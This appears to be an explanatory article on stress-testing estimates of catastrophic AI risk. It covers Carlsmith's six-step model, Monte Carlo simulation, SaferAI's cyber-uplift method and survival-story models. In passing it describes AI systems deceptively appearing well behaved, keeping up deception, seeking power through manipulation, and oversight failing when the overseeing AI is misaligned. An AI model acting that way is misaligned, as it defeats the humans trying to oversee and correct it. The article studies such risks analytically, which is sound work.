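# Stress-testing estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, and deciding when the estimates are unstable

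## What the estimates claim and why they are unstable

A probability of AI catastrophe, which people in the field often call p(doom), is someone's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to do permanent damage to humanity on the largest scale. Academics, forecasters and staff of AI companies have published many such estimates, ranging from about one in a thousand to about one in two. People now cite them in disputes over whether governments should slow the technology down.

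Stress-testing an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI means changing what the estimate is based on and seeing how much it changes. Some estimates of the chance or size of a catastrophe are calculated from a risk model, which is an explicit set of steps, probabilities and links. (The risk model is separate from the AI system, which engineers also call a model.) Others are a person's overall judgment, made without a calculation. Either kind is unstable if small, defensible changes to the inputs, the structure, the wording of the question or the choice of forecaster change it greatly.

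### Outcome, date and conditions

"A 10% chance of doom" is hard to interpret without a definition of doom. The word might mean human extinction, or it might mean existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but AI systems permanently hold all the power. Existential catastrophe is therefore at least as likely as extinction, and may be much more likely. Someone who puts existential catastrophe at 20%, and expects one in five such catastrophes to kill everyone, should put extinction at 4%, and a newspaper could report either figure as that person's p(doom).

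News reports can change an estimate's deadline just as easily. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems act in line with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gave that deadline in its body but "this decade" in the summary at the top, which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) instead made the outcome less clear by using the word "could". The chance that AI systems will be able to kill everyone may be far higher than the chance that they do it.

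The probability that a catastrophe happens by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later, but it is less clear whether people's answers follow this rule. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, the typical answer to a question about human extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, both with no deadline and with a limit of 100 years. The respondents may have thought nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may have given the date little thought.

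Some estimates of catastrophic risk assume that superhuman AI arrives, while others include the chance that it never does, and people quote both without saying which they mean. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a claim about what happens if labs build superhuman AI with present methods, according to the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). A reader could accept that claim and still give a low probability of catastrophe because they expect governments to stop the labs first.

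Changing both the outcome and the date in a question can affect the estimate more than any disagreement between people. 80,000 Hours reports in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* that even sceptics saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. A group of sceptics asked about existential catastrophe by 2100 gave a 0.1% chance.

### How far apart the published figures are

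That 0.1% comes from a 2023 study that asked sceptics and worried experts to work through their disagreement. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, opens *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief on uncertainty, by contrasting the sceptics' 0.1% with the worried group's 25%. He sometimes calls the outcome extinction, but the study's definition also included a collapse that keeps the human population tiny or destitute for at least a million years.

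Other figures come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, summarised by 80,000 Hours, and from the latest survey by AI Impacts, the research group that also polled 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, describes those results. The figure for Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, comes from a series of filmed interviews described in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania.

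| Who, and when | Estimate | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 0.1% | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 |
| Superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record), 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | 3% | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date |
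| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Worried group, 2023 | 25% | Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | No date reported |

Only some of these rows can be compared directly. Hubinger's figure is similar to the researchers' median, but his claim is much stronger because it covers a narrower outcome and allows only ten years for it to happen. The two 2023 groups answered the same question about the same outcome and date, and their estimates still differed by a factor of 250. In the 2022 tournament, the gap came from disagreement about what would follow the arrival of powerful AI. According to 80,000 Hours, both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%.

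The answers behind the survey row also vary widely. Portfolio pools three versions of the question and reports that 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the surveyors think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The median doubled from 5% to 10% in one year, which might be a response to news or might partly reflect who answered.

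### Carlsmith's six steps

Most of the figures above come without workings, but one well-known estimate includes all of them, which makes it useful for practice. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate how likely it is that by 2070 humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems that seek power because something is wrong with their objectives.

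His argument concerns APS systems, which have advanced capability (they beat the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives) and strategic awareness (they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would bring). He divides the route to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

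| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
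| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So the estimate is about 5%. Carlsmith explains what makes each step uncertain. At step 3, for instance, he expects ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems, and public backlash and liability to make companies wary of the rest. But competition may push less careful companies to deploy anyway, and a system might deceptively appear better behaved than it is. At step 5, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control, and the world might well recover control of the situation in between.

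In May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new values for the steps, so the 2021 values are still the ones to use. He treats the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking systems, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six steps were false. He leaves out other dangers, such as AI that gives power to the wrong people.

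The same opinions in the table also give different estimates depending on which steps are taken as given. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and who accepts the other five values, can drop step 1 and gets about 8%. Taking the first three steps as given raises the estimate to about 25%.

### Randomness and ignorance

A probability can express two different kinds of uncertainty. Lohn distinguishes them by asking how likely a star is on the next roll of a six-sided die when someone has seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

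One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable answer. If the question is how confident the evidence allows anyone to be that a star will come up, the answer is 1/6, because only one side out of six definitely has one. And if the question is whether a star could come up, four sides might have one, which gives 4/6. (Lohn's technical names for the last two quantities are Belief and Plausibility.)

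Which face lands on top is random. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the world itself. Not knowing what is on the hidden faces is epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about the world. Turning the die over would remove the epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness, and would show whether the true chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. Answering 1/3 after seeing only three sides means assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, which may be sensible. But someone who has seen all six sides could also answer 1/3, and a listener couldn't tell from the answer alone how much each person knew.

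Lohn thinks that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes almost entirely from ignorance rather than randomness. Break-ins to computer networks are common enough for analysts to collect statistics, so randomness can be the main source of uncertainty about them. New existential risks have no such record of repeated events. Even where researchers have measured something, the measurement covers only part of the question. Lohn cites evidence that AI models keep up a deception 85% of the time, but notes that experts don't know when a model would start deceiving or how society would react.

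He concludes that probability is often the wrong frame for AI risk. Carlsmith is just as open about how little he knows, but he publishes a number because he thinks "significant risk" is even less informative and that people's actions amount to bets about the future whether or not they state the odds. Both have a point. A single number, such as 1/3, is enough for betting on the next roll, but deciding whether to pay to see the hidden sides requires knowing how many there are.

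### Where the instability comes from

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two difficulties in the field. Experts disagree about both the scenarios and the values that go into them, and well-calibrated values are hard to elicit from experts. A stress test can therefore target the scenarios, the values, or the way the values were elicited.

Input uncertainty is not knowing the right values for the numbers in a risk model. If Carlsmith had said 60% instead of 40% at steps 3 and 5, and changed nothing else, his total estimate would have risen from 5% to nearly 12%. His own low-end and high-end values for the steps give totals of about 1% and about 40%.

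Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether the model has the right steps and links. For example, if we added an independent route to catastrophe, such as people using AI to seize power, and gave it a 5% chance, the total would roughly double to 10% even though all six original values stayed the same.

**Elicited judgment.** The values come from people, whose answers depend on how they are asked and on the day. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but gave all occupations an even chance of being automatable only by 2098. The surveyors could not fully explain the 56-year gap between such similar milestones. Carlsmith writes in a footnote that his own central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind at the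 time.

### Why nobody can score the estimates

People usually test forecasts by comparing them with outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand days and it rains on about a hundred of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. Estimates of AI catastrophe can't be tested this way because no such catastrophe has happened, and if one caused extinction, nobody would be left to check the estimates.

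Waiting would not help much in deciding which group to trust. If there has been no catastrophe by 2100, neither group will have been refuted, because the sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the worried group gave it 75%. A reader who began by trusting the two groups equally should then favour the sceptics by 57 to 43. That small shift would take seventy-odd years of observation and would come long after any decision that depended on it.

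Engineers can estimate the risk of a rare disaster by breaking it into smaller events that they can observe, then combining the probabilities of those events. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues take as a founding example, did this for the failure of a nuclear plant. Carlsmith's six steps look similar, but there are no failure records for them as there are for pumps and valves. Jackson and colleagues add that the classical method assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which is a poor fit for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings.

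Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, the International Business Times reports, he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". The two remarks conflict less than they seem to. *Big bang, low bar* draws a comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed during its 1986 launch after engineers had warned against launching, with no large statistical trials to support them. The paper argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and based on experts' qualitative opinions, but that there is nothing better to work with when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

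## Testing the numbers that go into a model

When an estimate comes with a risk model, the simplest way to test it is to keep the model's steps and change the numbers, which analysts call sensitivity analysis. They usually change one input at a time, then several together, and finally replace every input with a range of values to see the range of answers.

### One input at a time, then several

Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate is the product of six probabilities, so changing any one of them changes the estimate by the same proportion. For example, halving one halves the estimate. The probabilities differ only in how far they can rise, since none can exceed 100%.

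| Step | Carlsmith's value | Total if this value is halved | Total if this step is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced planning systems are feasible | 65% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power | 65% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
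| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 2.6% | 5.4% |

Analysts can't tell which step matters most until they estimate how wrong each number might be. A step at 95% that hardly anyone disputes needs less attention than a step at 40% that reasonable people put anywhere from 10% to 80%. Analysts should therefore vary each input over the range the evidence allows, rather than varying them all by the same percentage.

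Changing one input at a time also doesn't show the effect of several being wrong together. Raising either step 3 or step 5 to 60% adds 2.6 percentage points to the total, but raising both adds 6.4, because the second increase multiplies a total that is already larger. Few people would claim to know any of these probabilities to within ten percentage points. If all six values are ten points lower, the total is 1.6%, and if they are all ten points higher (with step 6 capped at 100%), it is 12.7%.

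### Drawing from distributions

A low total and a high total show how far the answer could move, but not how plausible the values in between are. To account for plausibility, the analyst replaces each number with a probability distribution, which gives the possible values and a weight for each. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws one value for every step, multiplies the values together, records the answer and repeats this thousands of times. Each answer is a probability of catastrophe, and the spread of the answers reflects ignorance about the right inputs.

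If the steps in the simulation are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. An analyst who gives Carlsmith's six steps very wide distributions, but keeps his values as the means, will therefore still get an average of 5.1%. The average changes only if the distributions have different means from his numbers, or if the steps depend on each other.

A small example shows how much the links between inputs matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the true probability of each is either 0.1 or 0.9, with both values equally likely. If the three values are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations. If they rise and fall together, there are only two.

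| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Chance of catastrophe | Weight if independent | Weight if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 0.9% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Two | 8.1% | 37.5% | 0% |
| All three | 72.9% | 12.5% | 50% |
| **Mean** | | **12.5%** | **36.5%** |

Linking the steps nearly triples the mean, although each step has the same possible values as before. Even if the analyst thinks there is only a 50% chance that the steps are linked, the mean is 24.5%.

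If the steps are independent, half the weight is on results of 0.9% or less and half on results of 8.1% or more. The median is by convention the midpoint between those two values, 4.5%, which is about a third of the mean. The mean is so much higher because the one combination in eight with three high values contributes 9.1 of its 12.5 percentage points. If the steps are linked, the median and the mean are both 36.5%, but their agreement doesn't make 36.5% a good estimate, because the real risk is either 0.1% or 72.9%.

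The link also changes how much an analyst can learn from studying one step. Learning that the first step has a probability of 0.9 raises the estimated chance of catastrophe to 22.5% if the steps are independent, and to 72.9% if they are linked.

Carlsmith's value for each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so his values allow for dependence between the events, but his errors may still be linked. If he has underestimated how hard it is to give AI systems reliable objectives, his values for steps 3, 4 and 5 could all be too low. If either all of his low-end values (a total of about 1%) or all of his high-end values (about 40%) were correct, and the two cases were equally likely, the mean would be about 20%, four times his central estimate.

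### How a survey average of 18.7% became 1.6%

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes online as Froolow, applied Monte Carlo simulation to a version of Carlsmith's model. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is invented. Froolow gave a headline figure of 1.6% and claimed that the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3%.

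The data came from 42 readers of online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They assumed that AGI would be invented, so Carlsmith's first step is unnecessary, and their estimates had no 2070 deadline. Froolow also added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately use AGI to cause a catastrophe. In the survey, an aligned system is roughly one that pursues the goals its developers intend, although Froolow admits that respondents understood the word differently.

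| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly everyone permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
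| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Answer when asked for the total directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The table can be used to test one number at a time. Putting the experts' 75.9% into the full group's column, and changing nothing else, raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%. More than half of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from the question of whether people could still contain a misaligned system that had gained some power. Froolow's simulations also suggested that this question is one of the most useful to research.

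To get from 18.7% to 1.6%, Froolow used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations. In each of 5,000 simulations, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers together. One low answer is enough to make the product small. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and the sixth answer can't raise that because it can't exceed 100%. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher.

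The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 results was 9.65%. The 1.6% is a different average, the geometric mean of odds. It comes from converting each probability to odds (20% becomes 1 to 4), multiplying all the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. Very small probabilities lower this average much more than they lower the arithmetic mean.

Much of the difference between 18.7% and 1.6% comes from the choice of average, though Froolow attributed it to uncertainty that other people had neglected. The survey table uses the geometric mean of odds at each step. Multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers at each step instead gives 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's mean, as the rule about independent steps predicts.

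Drawing each answer from a different person treats the answers as independent, but someone who is pessimistic about one question may be pessimistic about the others. When Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers and then averaged across respondents, the arithmetic mean was 17.3%. Missing answers make the comparison inexact, but mixing the respondents seems to have removed nearly half of the average risk. The geometric mean of odds changed less, from 1.6% to 2.3%. Froolow thought an error of that size was tolerable when the uncertainty covered a factor of ten or more.

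The claim that the risk is probably below 3% is weaker than the essay suggests. Only about 35% to 40% of the simulations based on the experts' answers produced a risk below that level. When Froolow, at a reader's request, dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%, because a handful of very low answers had been responsible for much of the headline result.

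### Which average a decision needs

The main objection to the 1.6% was that someone acting on their own uncertainty needs the arithmetic mean. One critic illustrated this with a bet on two coins, in which a player wins only if both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the player thinks the two rates are equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, with an arithmetic mean of 25%.

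Suppose the player wins $80 or loses $20. At 25%, the arithmetic mean of 1% and 49%, the player gains $5 on average and should accept the bet. The geometric mean of odds is about 9%, and at 9% the bet appears to lose about $11 on average, so the player would refuse. If many players took this bet, each with a freshly chosen second coin, about a quarter of them would win, so the arithmetic mean is the right one to use here.

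Froolow replied that either average was defensible and that the choice between them was not the point of the essay. Any single figure hides the difference between a world where the risk is low and one where it is high, and those worlds call for different policies. Froolow compared this to buying a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learning from a builder that the chance is 50% if an electrician called Smith wired it and 1% if someone else did. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because a Smith house needs rewiring and any other house needs very little.

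The reply is a good argument for reporting the whole distribution and for doing research before choosing a policy, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% estimate. An owner who has to buy insurance today, before finding out about Smith, still faces a 10% chance of fire. Even calculating the value of finding out requires arithmetic means, since the owner has to weight the cost of each possible house by its probability. The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend as a way to pool forecasts from different people, which is a separate problem.

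It is also difficult to treat the simulated results as possible worlds. Two people might both answer 50%, one because they think the outcome depends on something close to a coin toss, and the other because they think the problem is either very easy or nearly hopeless and can't tell which. Froolow's survey didn't let respondents give a distribution, so both would have entered the same number. The simulation shows how much the answers varied, which is weak evidence of how likely the world is to be safe.

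### From AI capabilities to expected damage

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has developed a more elaborate procedure for risks with some historical data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks in which criminals or governments use AI.

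1. **Choose scenarios.** Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Established lists of these gave 560 combinations, and the team chose nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.
2. **Build a risk model for each one.** Expected annual damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a product of up to 14 stages, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers.
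3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the damage to expect if attackers get no useful help from AI. It comes from past incidents, published statistics and expert review. To check one reviewer's attention, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he disputed all three.
4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** The cyber study used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.
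5. **Estimate the uplift.** Uplift is the change that AI makes to each number in the risk model. Experts imagine an AI system that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimate each number for attackers who have full access to it.
6. **Simulate.** The team fits a distribution to each estimate, draws from the distributions many times and calculates the damage each time.

At the fifth step, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their reasons with the other experts and answer again. This takes a lot of work, since a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, required 50 such estimates from each person. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team got the estimates from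 a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by telling it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

For the sixth step, Murray and colleagues use Beta distributions, which suit probabilities because they stay between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a relative of the Beta called the PERT distribution. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If an expert thinks there are most likely 20 groups of attackers, but possibly as few as 10 or as many as 90, the mean is 30, well above the best guess, because the range extends much further above 20 than below it.

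The simulation also avoids the problem that mixing respondents caused for Froolow. In each draw, the computer picks one expert and takes every number from that person's distributions, so a pessimist's answers stay together. The method still leaves out some links, such as the one between the number of attackers and the chance of success. More criminals would presumably attempt an attack that had become easier.

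### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. The cyber study also estimated the damage if AI could solve every task in the two benchmarks, which was significantly higher still.

The intervals around these results are lopsided. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the one scenario that human experts assessed, the mean increase was higher than more than three quarters of the simulated values, because a minority of very damaging draws pulled it up. The experts' distributions also had longer tails when the hypothetical AI was more capable, but the LLM's distributions showed no such pattern.

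Murray and colleagues could compare the LLM with the human experts on that scenario. The LLM's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its inputs, such gaps compound, so an estimator that looks adequate on each input can still be badly wrong about the total. In places, the experts' estimate of the total increase was more than ten times the LLM's.

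In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage, expected damage was lower with AI than without it, partly because the LLM predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers. But the team also found that the LLM had often replaced a wide, skewed baseline range with a narrow, symmetric one, which by itself lowers the mean. For example, the baseline of 10, 20 and 90 used above has a mean of 30. If the LLM's range with AI is 15, 21 and 27, the best guess rises but the mean drops to 21. The apparent benefit to defenders could therefore come largely from overconfident ranges from the LLM.

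The first of two further calculations to find which inputs mattered divided the change in damage among the four factors using Shapley values, a method for sharing out credit. When a model only multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its own increase. If attempts double and the chance of success quadruples, damage rises eightfold, and attempts get one third of the credit. No factor contributed most in all nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker did not contribute most in any.

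The second calculation compared how much each factor contributed to the uncertainty. It used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of total damage changes once the value of one factor is known. All four factors contributed about equally, so researchers could not make the total much more certain by estimating just one of them more precisely.

The team describes its figures as illustrative and advises against basing decisions directly on them. The figures are more useful for showing where an estimate is fragile.

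### Signs of a bad test

Ranges that are too narrow are easy to miss because the test then appears to confirm the original estimate, whatever it was. Froolow demonstrated this by moving each of Carlsmith's values by no more than 1% and rerunning the simulation, which gave almost exactly the original estimate, so it matters where the ranges came from. SaferAI checked whether its nine experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another, so some of the experts were probably too sure of themselves.

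Another bad sign is a simulation that draws each step's probability independently without a stated reason. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between probabilities. A simple remedy is to rerun the simulation with all the probabilities rising and falling together, which gives the highest mean that the chosen distributions allow. Dependence can also make the mean lower than independence implies. For example, if early signs of danger make governments more careful, a high probability at one step goes with a low probability at a later one.

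A report that gives only the median leaves out the high end of the distribution, which matters most for catastrophes. In the example with three independent steps, the median is 4.5%, but there is a one-in-eight chance that the risk is 72.9%. The report should also give the mean and several percentiles. Even those can miss the worst outcomes. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total where rare, extreme losses matter, because their experts give ranges for average damage and not for the worst possible year. They recommend modelling such losses separately. In the cyber study, they add that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

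## Testing the structure of a model

Sensitivity analysis can't reveal a missing step or a wrong link. To test for those, an analyst has to build the model another way and check whether the estimate changes.

A model's structure can matter more than any of its inputs. For example, if six independent steps each have a probability of 50%, a catastrophe that requires all six has a probability of 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. If survival requires all six instead, the probability of catastrophe is about 98.4%.

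Many structures fall between those two. Suppose catastrophe can happen by two separate routes, each with three steps, and every step still has a probability of 50%. Each route then has a 12.5% chance of leading to catastrophe, and the chance that at least one does is 23.4%. Engineers draw such structures as fault trees. As Touzet and colleagues explain, the analyst starts from the disaster and works backwards, joining causes with "and" where the disaster needs all of them, and with "or" where any one is enough. Carlsmith joins his six steps only with "and".

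### Soares's objection to long chains

Nate Soares objected in 2022 that Carlsmith's structure treats catastrophe as the exception, which happens only if six things all go wrong. Soares thinks disaster is the default, because many groups are trying to build powerful AI and any one of them could cause the catastrophe, while preventing it takes several successes. For instance, someone has to build a system with safe goals and then use it quickly enough to remove the danger from everyone else's systems.

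Estimates built from long chains of steps can also come out too low. People are reluctant to give a probability near 100% to something that has never happened. If the right value for each of six steps is 95%, the total is 74%, but someone who never goes above 80% will get at most 26%. People may also forget to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If companies have already deployed dangerous systems despite warnings, the remaining safeguards are probably weaker than they look today. And the chain may leave out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's fourth step requires over $1 trillion of damage, but AI systems that gained power through manipulation and economic pressure might do little visible damage until it was too late to stop them.

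Defenders of decomposition can reply that these are mistakes in filling in a chain, and that careful people can correct them. A consistent set of beliefs gives the same answer in either form, since a 5.1% chance that all six steps happen is also a 94.9% chance that at least one doesn't. The 1.6% and the 98.4% differ because the first assumes that a single success saves humanity, while the second assumes that a single failure ruins it. Writing out the steps forces people to say which assumption they accept, and gives critics a particular number to dispute. A list of requirements for survival is also biased, because it leaves out the possibility that people survive by improvising something nobody had planned.

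One practical check is to merge several steps and estimate their combined probability directly. Carlsmith's last three values multiply to 24.7%. Someone might accept all three, but say 50% when asked directly how likely an existential catastrophe is once the first three steps have happened. That answer would raise the total from 5.1% to 10.4%, so the person needs to work out which of the two judgments to trust. Froolow's survey respondents also gave a higher figure when asked directly, though the gap was smaller.

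The form of a model also affects whether uncertainty seems to raise or lower the risk. In the example where catastrophe requires three independent steps, each with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, the median risk was 4.5% and the mean was 12.5%. If survival requires those three steps instead, the median risk is 95.5% and the mean is 87.5%. Reporting only medians therefore makes the same uncertainty look reassuring in the first model and alarming in the second.

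### Survival stories

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne published a model in 2025 that starts from survival. Humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
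- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom requires all four safeguards to fail. Its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each safeguard has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 6.25%.

*What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) argues that a 50% chance of oversight succeeding is too high, even as an estimate by someone who knows nothing about oversight. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseer is itself aligned, so those methods are useless once alignment has failed. Grossi splits the 50% equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and keeps only the second 25%. Oversight then has a 75% chance of failing, and the probability of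 doom is 9.4%, which is 1.5 times the previous figure (Grossi puts the increase at roughly a third). When he also accounts for oversight methods that depend on a successful research ban, the probability of doom rises to 10.4%.

Grossi is right that the safeguards may depend on one another, but his arithmetic is less convincing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had already defined their 50% as the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, so anyone who meant it that way doesn't need to subtract anything. His values also conflict. He assumes that alignment has a 50% chance and that aligned AI always provides oversight, so oversight by aligned AI should have a 50% chance of working, but he gives it only 25%. The example is better evidence of how little "50% because I don't know" means. Three equally ignorant people could get 6.25%, 9.4% or 10.4%, depending on how they divide up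 the possibilities.

Trying one safeguard can also weaken another. Grossi suggests that nuclear accidents reduced funding for research, which left the world with older and less safe reactors. An attempted ban on AI research might likewise leave methods of oversight out of date if powerful AI arrived anyway. Suppose the attempt raises the chance of a lasting ban from 50% to 60%, but lowers the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 30% if the ban fails. The probability of doom then rises from 6.25% to 7%, which an analyst who changed one input at a time would miss.

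Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also suggest a fifth safeguard for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Grossi points out that there is no way to choose its value. At 50%, it cuts the probability of doom from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability drops to 0.4%. He concludes that the model probably can't support a number or even a range without some assumption about the unknown stories. That goes a little too far, because an extra safeguard can only lower the probability, so 6.25% is an upper limit if the other four values are right. But he also warns that the unknown stories might affect the known ones, in which case even that limit is unreliable.

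### Adding dates to the model

Froolow followed the essay on averages with one about structure, arguing that people who model AI risk put far more effort into refining numbers than into questioning the form of the model. The example was Carlsmith's chain, which gives the probability that a catastrophe happens, but whether one happens may depend on the order of events. If researchers learn in 2050 how to make AI reliably safe, they prevent a catastrophe that would have happened in 2060.

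Froolow therefore rebuilt the model as a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment and unrelated disasters such as nuclear war. The dates came from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution in 2060. In a model that used only those medians, the solution would always arrive a few years too late, even though about a fifth of respondents expected it to come first.

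The spread of dates matters as well as the median. Suppose a catastrophe is due in 2040, 2050 or 2060, and a solution in 2045, 2055 or 2065, with all nine combinations equally likely. The median date for the solution is five years after the median date for the catastrophe, but the solution comes first in three of the nine combinations, so it prevents the catastrophe a third of the time.

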